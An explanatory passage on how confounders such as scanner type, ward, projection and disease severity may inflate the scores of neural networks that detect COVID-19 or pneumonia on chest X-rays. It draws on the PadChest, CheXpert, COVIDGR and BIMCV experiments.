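The ward differences also create a possible shortcut. The emergency department in Portugal used a Samsung machine, while the inpatient wards and intensive care used machines from other manufacturers. A network trained in that hospital could use the type of machine to estimate how common COVID-19 was in the ward. Pedrosa and colleagues trained a network on the hospital's own images, and its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73. They don't report separate results for each machine, so it isn't clear how much of that AUC came from distinguishing between patients in the same ward.

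Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues found that single-hospital data can be badly confounded even when projection is constant. They trained networks to separate pneumonia from healthy controls using only back-to-front images from PadChest. With the lungs removed from the images, the AUC was still almost 0.88. On CheXpert, also from one hospital, it was about 0.74. They suggest that a hospital may screen most patients in one place and send suspicious cases to another, with different equipment. Replacing the lung outlines with rectangles made no significant difference on the Valencian images, so the outlines probably did not explain the result. Some of the score could still reflect medical signs outside the lungs.

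Researchers can remove some of these differences when they choose the images. Pedrosa and colleagues also used COVIDGR, a set of 426 positive and 426 negative X-rays from a hospital in Granada. Every image was taken with the same equipment and projection, and every patient had a laboratory test within 24 hours of the X-ray. A network further trained on this set had an average AUC of 0.83. Differences in equipment or projection can't explain that score. But the images were selected by hand to balance the two groups, and the dataset doesn't include patients' ages, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

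In the BIMCV experiment, the network scored near chance when boxes covered the lungs. Projection, machines and printed markers all leave traces outside the boxes, so the network should have done better than chance if any of these had strongly separated infected from uninfected patients. The margin of error leaves room for a weak clue of this kind, and the boxes could also have hidden breathing tubes and monitor cables along with the lungs.

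Severity is harder to exclude as an explanation because it is visible in the lungs. If the infected BIMCV patients were sicker on average, a network could reach 0.73 by recognising extensive pneumonia of any kind. RadEdit's same-source classifier could have done the same. To test this, researchers would need to compare COVID-19 patients with equally ill patients who had other kinds of pneumonia, from the same wards and the same weeks.
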